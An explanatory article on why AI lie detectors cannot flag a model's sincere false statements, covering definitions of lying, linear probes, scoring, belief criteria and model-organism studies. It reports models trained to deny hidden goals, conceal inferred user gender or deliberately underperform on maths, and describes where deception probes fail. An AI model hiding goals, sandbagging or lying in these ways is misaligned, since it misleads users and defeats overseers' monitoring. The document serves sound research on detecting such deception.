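# Why AI lie detectors miss sincere false statements

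## Lies, honest mistakes and what a lie detector looks for

An AI lie detector estimates whether a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, believes what it has just said. Researchers want these tools mainly for cases where nobody can easily check the answer. A company might want to know whether its model has a hidden goal, or whether the model believes its own research when no one on the staff can follow it. Some detectors use the model's internal computations, while others use its answers to further questions or its written reasoning. They look for a mismatch between what the model says and what it believes, and there is no mismatch when the model believes something false and says it.

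### What makes a statement a lie

A statement is a claim about how things are, and it is true if things are that way. A belief is what the speaker takes to be true, and a statement is sincere when the speaker believes it. People disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. In this field the word usually has a modest sense, which is what a model treats as true across contexts, in its answers, its reasoning and its use of the claim.

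Philosophers mostly start from the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which says that to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. This definition does not depend on whether the statement is actually false. In the encyclopedia's example, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The claim is false, but George believes it, so he is not lying.

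The theologian Augustine argued long ago, in *On Lying*, that whether someone lies depends on what they believe, not on whether their statement is true. A person can therefore say something false without lying, or lie by saying something true that they believe is false. He described the liar as having a "double heart", with one thought in his mind and another in his words. He still faulted sincere speakers who treat something unknown as known, but he called them "erring and rash" rather than liars.

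Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Suppose a witness who is afraid of the defendant gives testimony he believes false, without wanting anyone to accept it. Many would still call that a lie, and a sizeable group of philosophers drops the intention requirement because of cases like this. AI researchers have mostly dropped it too. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, count any statement that the model believes false as a lie, even when the user asked for a wrong answer. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use the term "knowing falsehood" for the same thing, to avoid arguments about intent. A lie in this sense is a statement the model makes while believing it false, and a sincere false statement, or honest mistake, is a false statement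 that the model believes.

Researchers disagree about whether a momentary slip counts as a lie. Suppose a model generally knows the right answer but gets confused halfway through a problem and writes down a wrong one. Wang and colleagues would count that as a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, would not, because they require the model to know it is lying in the same context where it lies. This disagreement does not extend to settled errors. If a model states across many different contexts that Toronto is the capital of France, Wang and colleagues call that a genuine error and explicitly exclude it from lying.

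### Four models and the capital of Australia

Suppose someone asks four models for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

- Model A believes it is Canberra and says Canberra.
- Model B believes it is Sydney and says Sydney.
- Model C believes it is Canberra and says Sydney.
- Model D believes it is Sydney and says Canberra, meaning to mislead.

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
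|---|---|---|
| **The model believes it** | A: sincere and right | B: sincere false statement |
| **The model disbelieves it** | D: a lie that happens to be true | C: ordinary lie |

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) presents the same grid with labels from linguistics. It calls A's answer an "objective truth", B's an "erroneous truth", C's an "objective lie" and D's an "erroneous lie". "Erroneous truth" is a confusing name for a false sentence, but it means that the speaker is being truthful and has the facts wrong.

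Although Model D looks contrived, it has a literary precedent in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by sending them to a cemetery, and the comrade they are hunting turns out to be there. Under the traditional definition, this is a lie. Some philosophers, like one dictionary definition, also require the statement to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues side with the traditional view and note that a knowing falsehood can be objectively true.

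The important pair for lie detection is B and C. Both answer "Sydney", which is wrong, but one model is mistaken and the other is lying. They differ only in what they believe, so telling them apart requires evidence of belief beyond that one answer.

The grid leaves out some cases. A model may be guessing, have no stable view on the question, or have learned to recite a false sentence by rote. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares this last case to a stick insect, whose disguise doesn't depend on any belief. The paper argues that a falsehood detector should cover only known falsehoods, where the model believes one thing and states the opposite.

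### Honesty and accuracy

Model B is honest and inaccurate. Model C is accurate in its beliefs and dishonest. The clearest early statement of this distinction for AI comes from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, who define three properties of an AI system:

- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.
- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.

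A system that is honest and free of delusion is also truthful. Honesty alone does not guarantee that a statement is true, as model B shows. A true answer does not establish honesty either, since model D gives one while being both dishonest and deluded. A test of truthfulness compares the statement with the facts, while a test of honesty compares it with the system's beliefs.

Evans and colleagues recommended that society hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness and not rely on honesty alone. One reason was that nobody knew how to establish what an arbitrary system believes. Another was that a system can meet an honesty standard through what they call "strategic delusion". If training rewards both honesty and a false claim, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the claim. Such training would turn model C into model B, and an honesty check would record the change as an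 improvement.

(Their use of "lie" is different from the one above, which can trip up anyone reading the older work. For them an AI lie is a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, whatever the speaker believes. They thought it unclear how to ascribe beliefs to the systems of 2021, and they pointed out that the harm doesn't depend on the belief anyway.)

Researchers were slow to build this distinction into benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) says that earlier honesty tests often conflate a model's lack of knowledge with active deception. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made the same criticism in *The MASK Benchmark* and built a test to separate the two. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The testers first put the model under some pressure to misstate the fact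 and record its statement. They then ask about the fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and record the model's belief. A model is honest if its statement matches its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the answer key. If the neutral answers don't agree, the testers record "no belief" and don't count a lie. By these definitions, model B is honest but inaccurate, model C is dishonest but accurate, and model D is neither honest nor accurate.

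Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (-0.60). The models dated from early 2025 or earlier and came from several companies with different training methods. Ren and colleagues attribute the honesty scores more to design decisions and later training than to size. The result is therefore good evidence that a rising score on factual questions is little indication of honesty, but weak evidence that scale makes models dishonest.

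### Activations, layers, probes and fine-tuning

A language model breaks text into short pieces and passes them through a series of layers, each of which performs calculations on the previous layer's output. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each piece of text, called an activation. Activations change with every new sentence, but the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the calculations run, change only if someone trains the model further.

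Fine-tuning is further training in which developers adjust a finished model's weights on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Lie-detection researchers often use it to create lying models to test on, such as one that infers the user's gender and denies knowing it. This method is less reliable than it sounds because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or have learned to repeat the sentence automatically.

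A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. The simplest sort is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight of its own and adds up the results to get a score. One way to find those weights is to average the activations from a set of lies, average the activations from a set of honest statements, and subtract:

direction = (mean activation on lies) − (mean activation on honest statements)

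The score of a new statement is then the dot product of its activation with that direction, so statements whose activations lean towards the lies score higher. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) builds its detectors this way from role-played honest and deceptive characters. It describes linear probes as the lie detectors that need the least computation, since the model does not have to run a second time. Their main weakness, according to the paper, is that a probe trained on one kind of lie often fails on another. Training rewards any difference between the two groups of examples, which may be a difference in wording or topic.

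Because of this, the examples matter more than the name on the probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes and finds that the biggest difference among them is the make-up of their training data; some that their developers present as deception probes in effect learn to detect lies. The main families are these:

- A truth probe learns from the model's activations on statements labelled true and false.
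- Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a truth-like direction without any labels, by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite scores.
- A deception probe learns from examples of honest and deceptive behaviour.
- A behavioural lie detector leaves the activations alone and uses the model's answers, its answer probabilities or its written reasoning.
- A correctness probe learns whether the model's own answers were right, as judged by an outside answer key, which makes it an error detector more than a lie detector.

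### How researchers score a detector

Most detectors output a number, and the user picks a threshold above which a statement counts as a suspected lie. The false-positive rate is the share of honest statements that score above the threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed. It measures how well the detector classifies statements, not whether the model's beliefs are right. A detector that flags nothing passes every honest statement and catches no lies, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

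AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest statement, so 0.5 is again guessing and 1 is perfect. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested one of their probes on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. One of the models is telling the truth, and nothing in the structure of the transcripts shows which. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold they used, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.95.

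An AUROC below 0.5 means that a detector usually ranks honest answers as more suspicious than lies. Al Zami and colleagues report an example from Liars' Bench, a public collection of model lies, in which a model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it can answer. The benchmark's standard probe scores 0.12 there on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. A similar probe at the model's middle layer has a good AUROC on the same lies, but it catches none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

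False positives matter most where lies are rare. In tests by Wang and colleagues, most detectors flagged around 5% of a model's replies to everyday requests. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, such a detector would flag about 5,000 of every 100,000 replies, and at most 100 of those flagged could be lies.

All of these figures also depend on which statements are in the test. For their prompted-lying test, Cooney and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to lie, and Wang and colleagues filter one of their tests in much the same way. The filter is reasonable, because without it nobody could tell whether a wrong answer was a lie or a mistake. But it also removes models B and D. That leaves only A and C, so nearly every false answer is a lie and nearly every true answer is honest. A detector of falsehood would therefore score almost the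 same as a detector of lying.

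## The argument that a lie detector cannot see an honest mistake

Tests that drop every question a model gets wrong cannot show what a detector does with model B, which is sincerely wrong about Australia's capital. A short argument predicts the result without a test:

1. A detector's score depends only on the statement, its context and the model's internal state.
2. Developers build the detector to respond when the statement and the model's belief disagree.
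3. In a sincere false statement, the statement and the belief agree.
4. So the detector scores a sincere false statement as it would score a sincere true one.

Compare model B, which answers Sydney, with model A, which answers Canberra. What makes one right and the other wrong is a fact about Australia, and the detector receives only text and numbers from the model. Neither model says anything it disbelieves, so both should get a low score. (A behavioural detector is in the same position, because the further answers it collects come from the same model. A tool that looks up the capital is a fact-checker.)

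The argument above supports the conclusion that a lie detector does not flag an honest mistake as a lie, but not the stronger conclusion that nothing in the model distinguishes its honest mistakes from its honest truths.

### The weak conclusion

The weak conclusion follows from the definition of a lie. Model B is not lying, so the detector should not flag its answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept this limit, saying their probes can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs.

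*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a partial check of this argument. Its detector asks the model unrelated questions after a suspect answer and estimates from the replies whether the model lied. The researchers put questions to truthful models, replaced the correct answers with wrong ones, and ran the detector. It still gave a low probability of lying, so a false answer alone is not enough to trigger it. But this only loosely matches the case of model B, because the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves and the models need not have believed them.

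### The strong conclusion and its extra premise

Model A and model B could both be sincere and still differ internally in a way that correlates with being right. For example, claims learned from many good sources might leave a different pattern in a model's activations than claims learned from a few bad ones. A lie detector would pass both kinds of claim, but another probe might separate them.

To rule this out, the argument needs a further premise: given the model's belief, its internal state carries no more information about the truth. This is a claim of conditional independence. Take a statement at random. Write Truth for whether it is true, Belief for whether the model believes it, and State for everything the detector receives, including the statement and its context as the model encodes them. The premise is then:

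P(Truth | Belief, State) = P(Truth | Belief)

In words, someone who already knows what the model believes learns nothing more about the truth by looking inside it. An equivalent version uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much State reduces the uncertainty about Truth that remains after learning Belief:

I(Truth; State | Belief) = 0

If this holds, no classifier of any complexity can help. The reason is the data-processing inequality, the rule that calculating with data cannot add information to it, which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply to probes. Let Score be any number that a classifier computes from State. There are two ways to split up what State and Score together reveal about Truth:

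I(Truth; State, Score | Belief) = I(Truth; State | Belief) + I(Truth; Score | Belief, State)

I(Truth; State, Score | Belief) = I(Truth; Score | Belief) + I(Truth; State | Belief, Score)

The term I(Truth; Score | Belief, State) is zero, because anyone who has State can calculate Score from it. The term I(Truth; State | Belief, Score) cannot be negative. Therefore:

I(Truth; Score | Belief) ≤ I(Truth; State | Belief) = 0

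Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements that it believes, and 900 of them are true. Under the premise, a threshold that flags 5% of the truths will on average also flag 5% of the mistakes. That makes 45 truths and 5 mistakes, so one in ten flagged statements is false, the same proportion as in all 1,000. The classifier's AUROC on these statements is 0.5.

Suppose a model believes 1,000 statements, 900 of them true, and disbelieves another 1,000, 900 of them false. A probe that perfectly reads the model's beliefs, and nothing else, would label 1,800 of the 2,000 statements correctly. So 90% accuracy on a mixed set of true and false statements is no evidence against the strong conclusion. Such evidence has to come from comparing true and false statements that the model believes, or true and false statements that it disbelieves.

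### Testing the extra premise

Taken literally, the premise is almost certainly false. In a study of grammar, Pimentel and colleagues show that a model's activations hold as much information about a property of a sentence as the sentence itself does, assuming that no two sentences produce identical activations. Their result also applies to other properties, including whether a sentence such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true. A large enough classifier could therefore recover the sentence from the activations and look up the answer in a learned table of facts. It would catch model B's mistake, but the knowledge would come from the table, which anyone could use to check the sentence without the model.

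It is more useful to ask how much a limited classifier can extract from the activations. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) uses the concept of "usable" information, which it defines relative to a family of probes, such as all linear probes. The paper gives the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, even though a reader without the key can't use it.

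The proof's claim about classifiers of any complexity no longer follows if information means what a limited learner can use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) shows that the data-processing inequality fails for this kind of information, since processing can make data more useful. If a linear probe finds nothing at one layer, a larger probe or a different layer might still find something.

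Hewitt and colleagues also provide a method that could test the premise. They designed it for properties such as a word's part of speech, but a researcher could use the model's belief as the baseline. This means training one probe on the belief alone and another on the belief together with the activations, then subtracting:

gain = performance(belief and activations) − performance(belief alone)

A reliable gain would mean that the activations contain usable information about the truth beyond the model's belief. The researcher would also need to test a probe that receives only the text, since models make more mistakes on some topics than on others. Using similar controls, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most of the "hidden knowledge" in earlier work to badly calibrated answer probabilities, leaving a gain of 0.008 to 0.076 in AUROC.

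Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010), in *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states*, made a similar comparison in people. Sixteen volunteers studied 210 faces and, about an hour later, lay in a brain scanner and judged whether they had seen each of 400 faces, half of which were new. They were right about 71% of the time. From the scans, a classifier could tell whether a face felt familiar, with an AUROC of 0.75 among faces the person had studied and 0.70 among new ones. It was much worse at telling whether the person had really seen the face when the feeling was the same. The researchers could test this only on low-confidence answers, where the AUROC was 0.59 for faces that felt familiar and 0.51 for faces that felt new. On the same low-confidence answers, the classifier detected the feeling itself with an AUROC of 0.67 among studied faces and 0.66 among new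 ones. Rissman and colleagues suspected that even the 0.59 might come from small differences in how familiar the faces felt. Murphy and Rissman (2020), in *Evidence of memory from brain data*, leave open whether the limit lies in the brain or in the technology, and say that a 2016 follow-up produced too few false memories to test it. The study is therefore weak evidence about language models, because researchers can record a model's activations exactly, while a brain scanner measures blood oxygen in cubes two or three millimetres wide.

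### Training labels can bring in truth from outside

Premise 1 limits what a detector receives when it scores a statement, but not what its developers used to build it. If they trained it on statements labelled true and false, the labels came from an answer key. Suppose the model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but the training set labels that statement false. Training then pushes the probe to give a low truth score to a statement the model believes. With enough such examples, the probe might learn some of the facts itself, or pick up a pattern that correlates with the model's errors. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that what existing probes capture partly reflects the researchers' labelling choices rather than the model's own knowledge.

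This objection does not refute premise 1, but it means that a probe's score need not match the model's belief. To find out whether the score follows belief or the answer key, researchers need cases where the two conflict. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected such cases from maths problems and from film questions whose answer is an actor's name. Each model answered every question eight times, and Lu kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. The model then judged whether one right answer and one wrong answer to each question were correct, and Lu kept the pairs where it was confident in both judgements.

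The test compares right answers that the model rejects with wrong answers that it endorses. A probe that had learned correctness should score the rejected right answers higher. Lu's probes usually favoured the endorsed wrong answers instead. One version, trained only on correctness labels, followed the model's judgement in all eight tests across subjects. In these cases, the labels added little information about truth beyond the model's own judgement. But the four models had at most 14 billion weights each, and the test used only questions on which the model's answers varied. It therefore excluded settled false beliefs, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

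### Belief comes in degrees

Premise 2 treats disagreement between statement and belief as a yes-or-no matter, but confidence comes in degrees. Model B would say "Sydney" whether it was 95% or 55% confident. A detector's score also comes in degrees, so it might rise as the model's confidence falls. If the confidence levels are accurate, 5% of the statements the model makes at 95% confidence are false, compared with 45% of those it makes at 55%. A detector that responds to doubt would then give honest mistakes a higher average score than honest truths. But it could not distinguish mistakes from truths that the model doubted equally, and it would flag many truths the model was unsure of.

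A model also has no real view on some statements, such as claims about people who never appeared in its training data. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* notes that a probe with only two categories has to label these true or false, and reports that one such probe did so with high confidence. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly cautions that its own truth probes may track how coherent or likely a sentence is rather than whether the model believes it.

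The obvious test is to compare the detector's scores for true and false sincere statements that the model makes with equal confidence. Confidence can be measured by, for instance, sampling many answers to the same question. If the difference in scores disappears, the detector was responding to doubt. Lie-detection tests that filter out the model's mistakes can't provide this evidence, because they remove the sincere false statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* samples five answers to each question but has this limitation.

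The extra premise behind the strong conclusion also has to allow for degrees of belief. If Belief records only yes or no, any information about confidence in the activations could refute the premise, since confidence is some guide to truth. The more demanding claim is that the activations add nothing about whether a statement is true, even for someone who knows exactly how confident the model is.

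### A model may hold conflicting representations

Premise 3, that a sincere statement agrees with the model's belief, assumes that the model has a single belief on the matter. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional company called Bird Labs when its instructions identified the user as a business customer, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with free-tier users. When the model denied having this goal, a probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of the denials to free-tier users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no such goal.

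If they are right, the same sentence from the same weights is a lie in one conversation and an honest mistake in another. The probe might also have missed a lie, and we cannot tell from its score which happened. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* stresses that researchers must track whether a model's beliefs persist across contexts. For model B, they could ask about Australia's capital in different roles and wordings, and set tasks that depend on the answer, such as planning a visit to the national parliament. If it sticks to Sydney throughout, premise 3 is fairly safe. Experiments that implant a false belief offer a more direct check, because the researchers know in advance which belief they tried to create.

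A harder case would be a model that answers and reasons as if Sydney were Australia's capital in every context, while its activations carry some trace of the correct answer, Canberra. Under the working definition of belief, this model still believes that the capital is Sydney, so its answer is an honest mistake. Premise 3 and the weak conclusion would still hold, but a probe that could detect the trace would refute the strong conclusion.

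## What it means to say that a model believes something

A model may say that Australia's capital is Sydney even if its activations carry a trace of "Canberra". Calling that answer an honest mistake depends on a working definition of belief. Some researchers would reject the description because they think language models have no beliefs and so can neither be sincere nor lie. Others are willing to use the word "belief" but disagree about what evidence justifies it.

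### The view that models have no beliefs

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argued that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, strictly speaking, have beliefs, because the model only generates likely continuations of text. On this view, models B and C, which both answer "Sydney", don't differ in sincerity, and a lie detector has nothing to find. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explained that he was objecting to a use of words, not making a claim about metaphysics. He is happy to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare model, but finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive.

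The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this argument confuses what a model is trained to do with how it comes to do it well. Tracking what is true may be one way to predict text well. Evolution selected for reproduction, not accuracy, and people still track the truth in some areas. The reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein say they are entirely open to finding that models have none.

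*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that beliefs and desires are the standard explanation of complex behaviour in people, so anyone who denies that models have them must offer an equally powerful explanation of what models do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is more cautious. It rejects several arguments that models cannot represent the world, but leaves open whether they have the kind of beliefs used in complex planning.

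Lie detection requires only that a model have some state that tracks what it treats as true and affects what it says. "Belief" is a convenient name for that state, and most other questions about what it means for a model to believe something can stay open. If the model has no such state, the detector is measuring something else.

### Four standards for a belief inside a model

With people, one way to measure belief is to pay for accurate forecasts. Suppose someone announces a probability x for a claim, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If they really believe the claim to degree p, they expect to receive:

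p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²]

The derivative with respect to x is 2(p − x), so the expected payment is highest when x = p. They do best by reporting what they believe. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. They propose looking for beliefs in the model's activations instead, and set four standards that a candidate representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

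- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the representation mostly marks true claims as true.
- Coherence: it is roughly consistent, gives the same result when someone rewords a sentence, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
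- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

The accuracy standard doesn't rule out model B for being wrong about Australia, because the standard applies to a set of easy questions and not to every belief. Herrmann and Levinstein compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but makes no such assumption about monetary policy. Similarly, a representation that gives the right capital for France, Japan and Canada, but Sydney for Australia, is a good candidate for a false belief.

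A representation can be both accurate and coherent without being a belief. For example, a probe might detect whether most Westerners believe a statement rather than whether it is true. These two properties coincide on most settled facts, and both can be consistent, but the probe would mark a popular misconception as true whether or not the model shared it. The use standard helps because researchers can alter an activation and see whether the model's output changes. A representation that doesn't affect the output is a poor candidate for a belief, however accurate it is.

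### Three kinds of evidence for belief

Hollinsworth and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something, and adopt criteria that are easier to apply. They write Bel_M(s | C) for "model M believes statement s in context C", and accept any one of three kinds of evidence for it:

1. The context contains clear evidence for s, such as a search result that states it.
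2. The context contains some pressure to deny s, and the model asserts s with high probability once a minimal edit removes the pressure.
3. The model did well in training on material that it could not have predicted well without taking s to be true.

Suppose a search result names Canberra and the model tells the user "Sydney". That is a lie by the first criterion. It is also a lie by the second if the prompt offers a reward for naming Sydney and the model answers "Canberra" when the offer is removed. Hollinsworth and colleagues call a lie contextual if the first criterion establishes the belief, and introspective otherwise. The model's written reasoning is part of the context, so an answer that contradicts a conclusion the model reached there can count as a lie.

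The first criterion is easy to apply, since anyone can label the transcript without knowing anything about the model. However, it assumes that the model took in the evidence it was shown. If the model overlooked the search result, its answer was an honest mistake and the label is wrong. The second criterion assumes that removing the pressure doesn't change the belief. The third works for false beliefs as well as true ones. For example, a model that learned from documents naming Sydney as Australia's capital would meet the criterion for believing that Sydney is the capital.

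### Verifying a hidden belief

Belief is hardest to establish in a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw, such as a secret it denies. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

Asking a model about itself doesn't establish what it believes. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has no known hidden objective, 22 yes-or-no questions, and it gave false confessions to four. It answered yes when asked about a "hidden objective" and no when asked about a "secret objective". A false confession that depends on the choice of adjective is probably neither a lie nor an honest mistake, because there is no sign of a stable belief behind it.

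The researchers then built 13 model organisms of their own from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. For example, some believe the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender, and others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English. To create them, the researchers gave the original model a prompt describing the secret behaviour, collected its responses, had another model edit them lightly, and fine-tuned on the results without the prompt. They discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

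Since the training examples included the reasoning, the models might have learned to recite it. So the researchers also tested some of them on tasks unlike those in training, where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. One task was to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. The French sentence marks the speaker's gender, and the model chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

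An older model organism, which other researchers had trained to believe that the user was female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time on these tasks. The other figures here are rates of intended rather than wrong assumptions, so they aren't directly comparable with that one. A later model organism, trained to believe that the user was male, assumed so 49% of the time. The new models made the intended assumption in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The maths models did better still, reasoning about underperforming on 94% of the new maths questions. Even a model with a firm belief would not reach 100%, because many of the tasks can be answered acceptably without using that belief.

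### Why verification is circular

Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. To test a detector, researchers need statements they know to be lies, so they have to show that the model believes otherwise. Any method that shows this has already detected the lie, so their test sets can contain only lies that some method can expose.

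Cooney and colleagues selected their models partly by reading the written reasoning, which biases the results by giving detectors that read the reasoning an advantage on those models. Lies that one method can expose may also be easier for other detectors to catch, but nobody knows how far the bias extends to them.

The problem also affects honest mistakes. Researchers need evidence that a model believes otherwise to call its false statement a lie, and they call it an honest mistake partly because they found no such evidence. If a model hid its beliefs so well that no method could find them, its lies would look like honest mistakes. Questioning the model in the same conversation may not help, because a model that is lying can lie again. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that researchers then have to rely on how the model behaves in other contexts, where its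 belief may differ.

Evidence from training avoids some of this difficulty, because researchers who train a belief into a model don't have to look for outputs that reveal the belief. Instead, they have to assume that the training produced a belief and not just a habit of saying certain words.

### A trained reflex

Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares this model to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The owner forms a false belief, but the dog may simply have learned that whining opens the door.

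When Alice asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney", there are at least three possible explanations. The model may know that this is wrong, in which case it is lying. Training may have taught it that the right answer is different when Alice is asking, in which case it is making an honest mistake. Or the name "Alice" may trigger a wrong answer that the model doesn't treat as either true or false. Under the stricter definition of Cooney and colleagues, this reflex is neither a lie nor an honest mistake. Wang and colleagues use a looser definition, under which it is a lie if the model believes the right answer when anyone else asks.

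Asking the model to plan Alice's visit to the national parliament would help to distinguish between these explanations. If it books her a flight to Canberra, it probably knew that "Sydney" was false. If it books a flight to Sydney, it is using the false claim in a different task, which is some evidence that it believes the claim.

A model can also say something it believes is false and openly admit it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a test in which a user asks a virology question, claims to be making a weapon, and demands a single letter as the answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. This is a lie in the broad sense, since the model believed the answer was false, but it is hardly an attempt to deceive.

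### A persona with different beliefs

Language models readily take on characters, and a character may believe things that the default assistant doesn't. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* tried two kinds of prompt on Google's Gemini models. One, from the MASK benchmark, cast the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture before promising that the facility was secure. Gemini almost always dropped this kind of character when told that it could stop role-playing. The other prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen. The researchers found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of this and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief. Prompting it with "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect.

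If they are right, Gemini's claim to be Qwen is an honest mistake, even though it gives its real name in other conversations. The agent's promise is harder to classify. If the model treats the scene as fiction, it is arguably not asserting anything, like an actor on stage, and its promise would be neither a lie nor a mistake. But if a lie is any statement the model believes is false, the promise is a lie.

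*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* treats the default assistant's beliefs as the model's beliefs. It compares every statement with what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, so a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it calls the Earth flat. This choice is practical, because users read the same falsehood whatever caused it. The study covers 15 personas, including a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*, with about 100 questions for each. Three models answered every question both as the assistant and in character, producing 8,916 responses.

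The first test compared true answers given under an assistant prompt with false answers given under a persona prompt. On Llama-3.3-70B, most of the eight probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. However, a probe could score this well just by recognising which prompt preceded the answer. When both answers followed the persona prompt, a probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Another, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Both probes now usually ranked the persona's false answer as more honest than the true one.

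Two further tests on the same model suggest that the did-you-lie probe responded more to whether an answer followed instructions than to whose belief it matched. This counts against defending the probes on the grounds that a flat-earther who calls the Earth round really is lying. In the first test, the prompt described a character who privately held a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", but did not tell the model to express it. The probe still ranked true answers above false ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. In the second, the model had to give its answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer was in that format. The probe's score dropped to 0.141.

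That can't be the whole explanation. On Gemma 4 31B, the same probe was nearly perfect on both of these tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Also, a prompt that mentions Nora's belief may not lead the model to adopt it. The researchers' own probe, trained partly on cases where the instructions required a wrong answer, scored 0.976 on Llama when both answers followed the persona prompt.

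*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether adopting a persona changes what the model itself represents as true. The study gave models 15 historical personas and collected claims that each persona would have accepted but that are now known to be false. For Darwin, one such claim was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The study scored the claims with truth probes, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. It also inserted a claim into the conversation as the model's own statement and then challenged the model ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."). In a separate test, it asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

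A prompt alone got Llama-3.3-70B to adopt the persona's identity in every answer, with little change in how it represented the claims. The study then compared three kinds of fine-tuning on the same model:

| Fine-tuning | Rise in truth score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 question-and-answer pairs in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
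| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training uses a written description of the persona's voice and worldview, followed by self-descriptions in character. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The emergent misalignment row is not directly comparable with the others because its rise of 0.28 comes from different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities.

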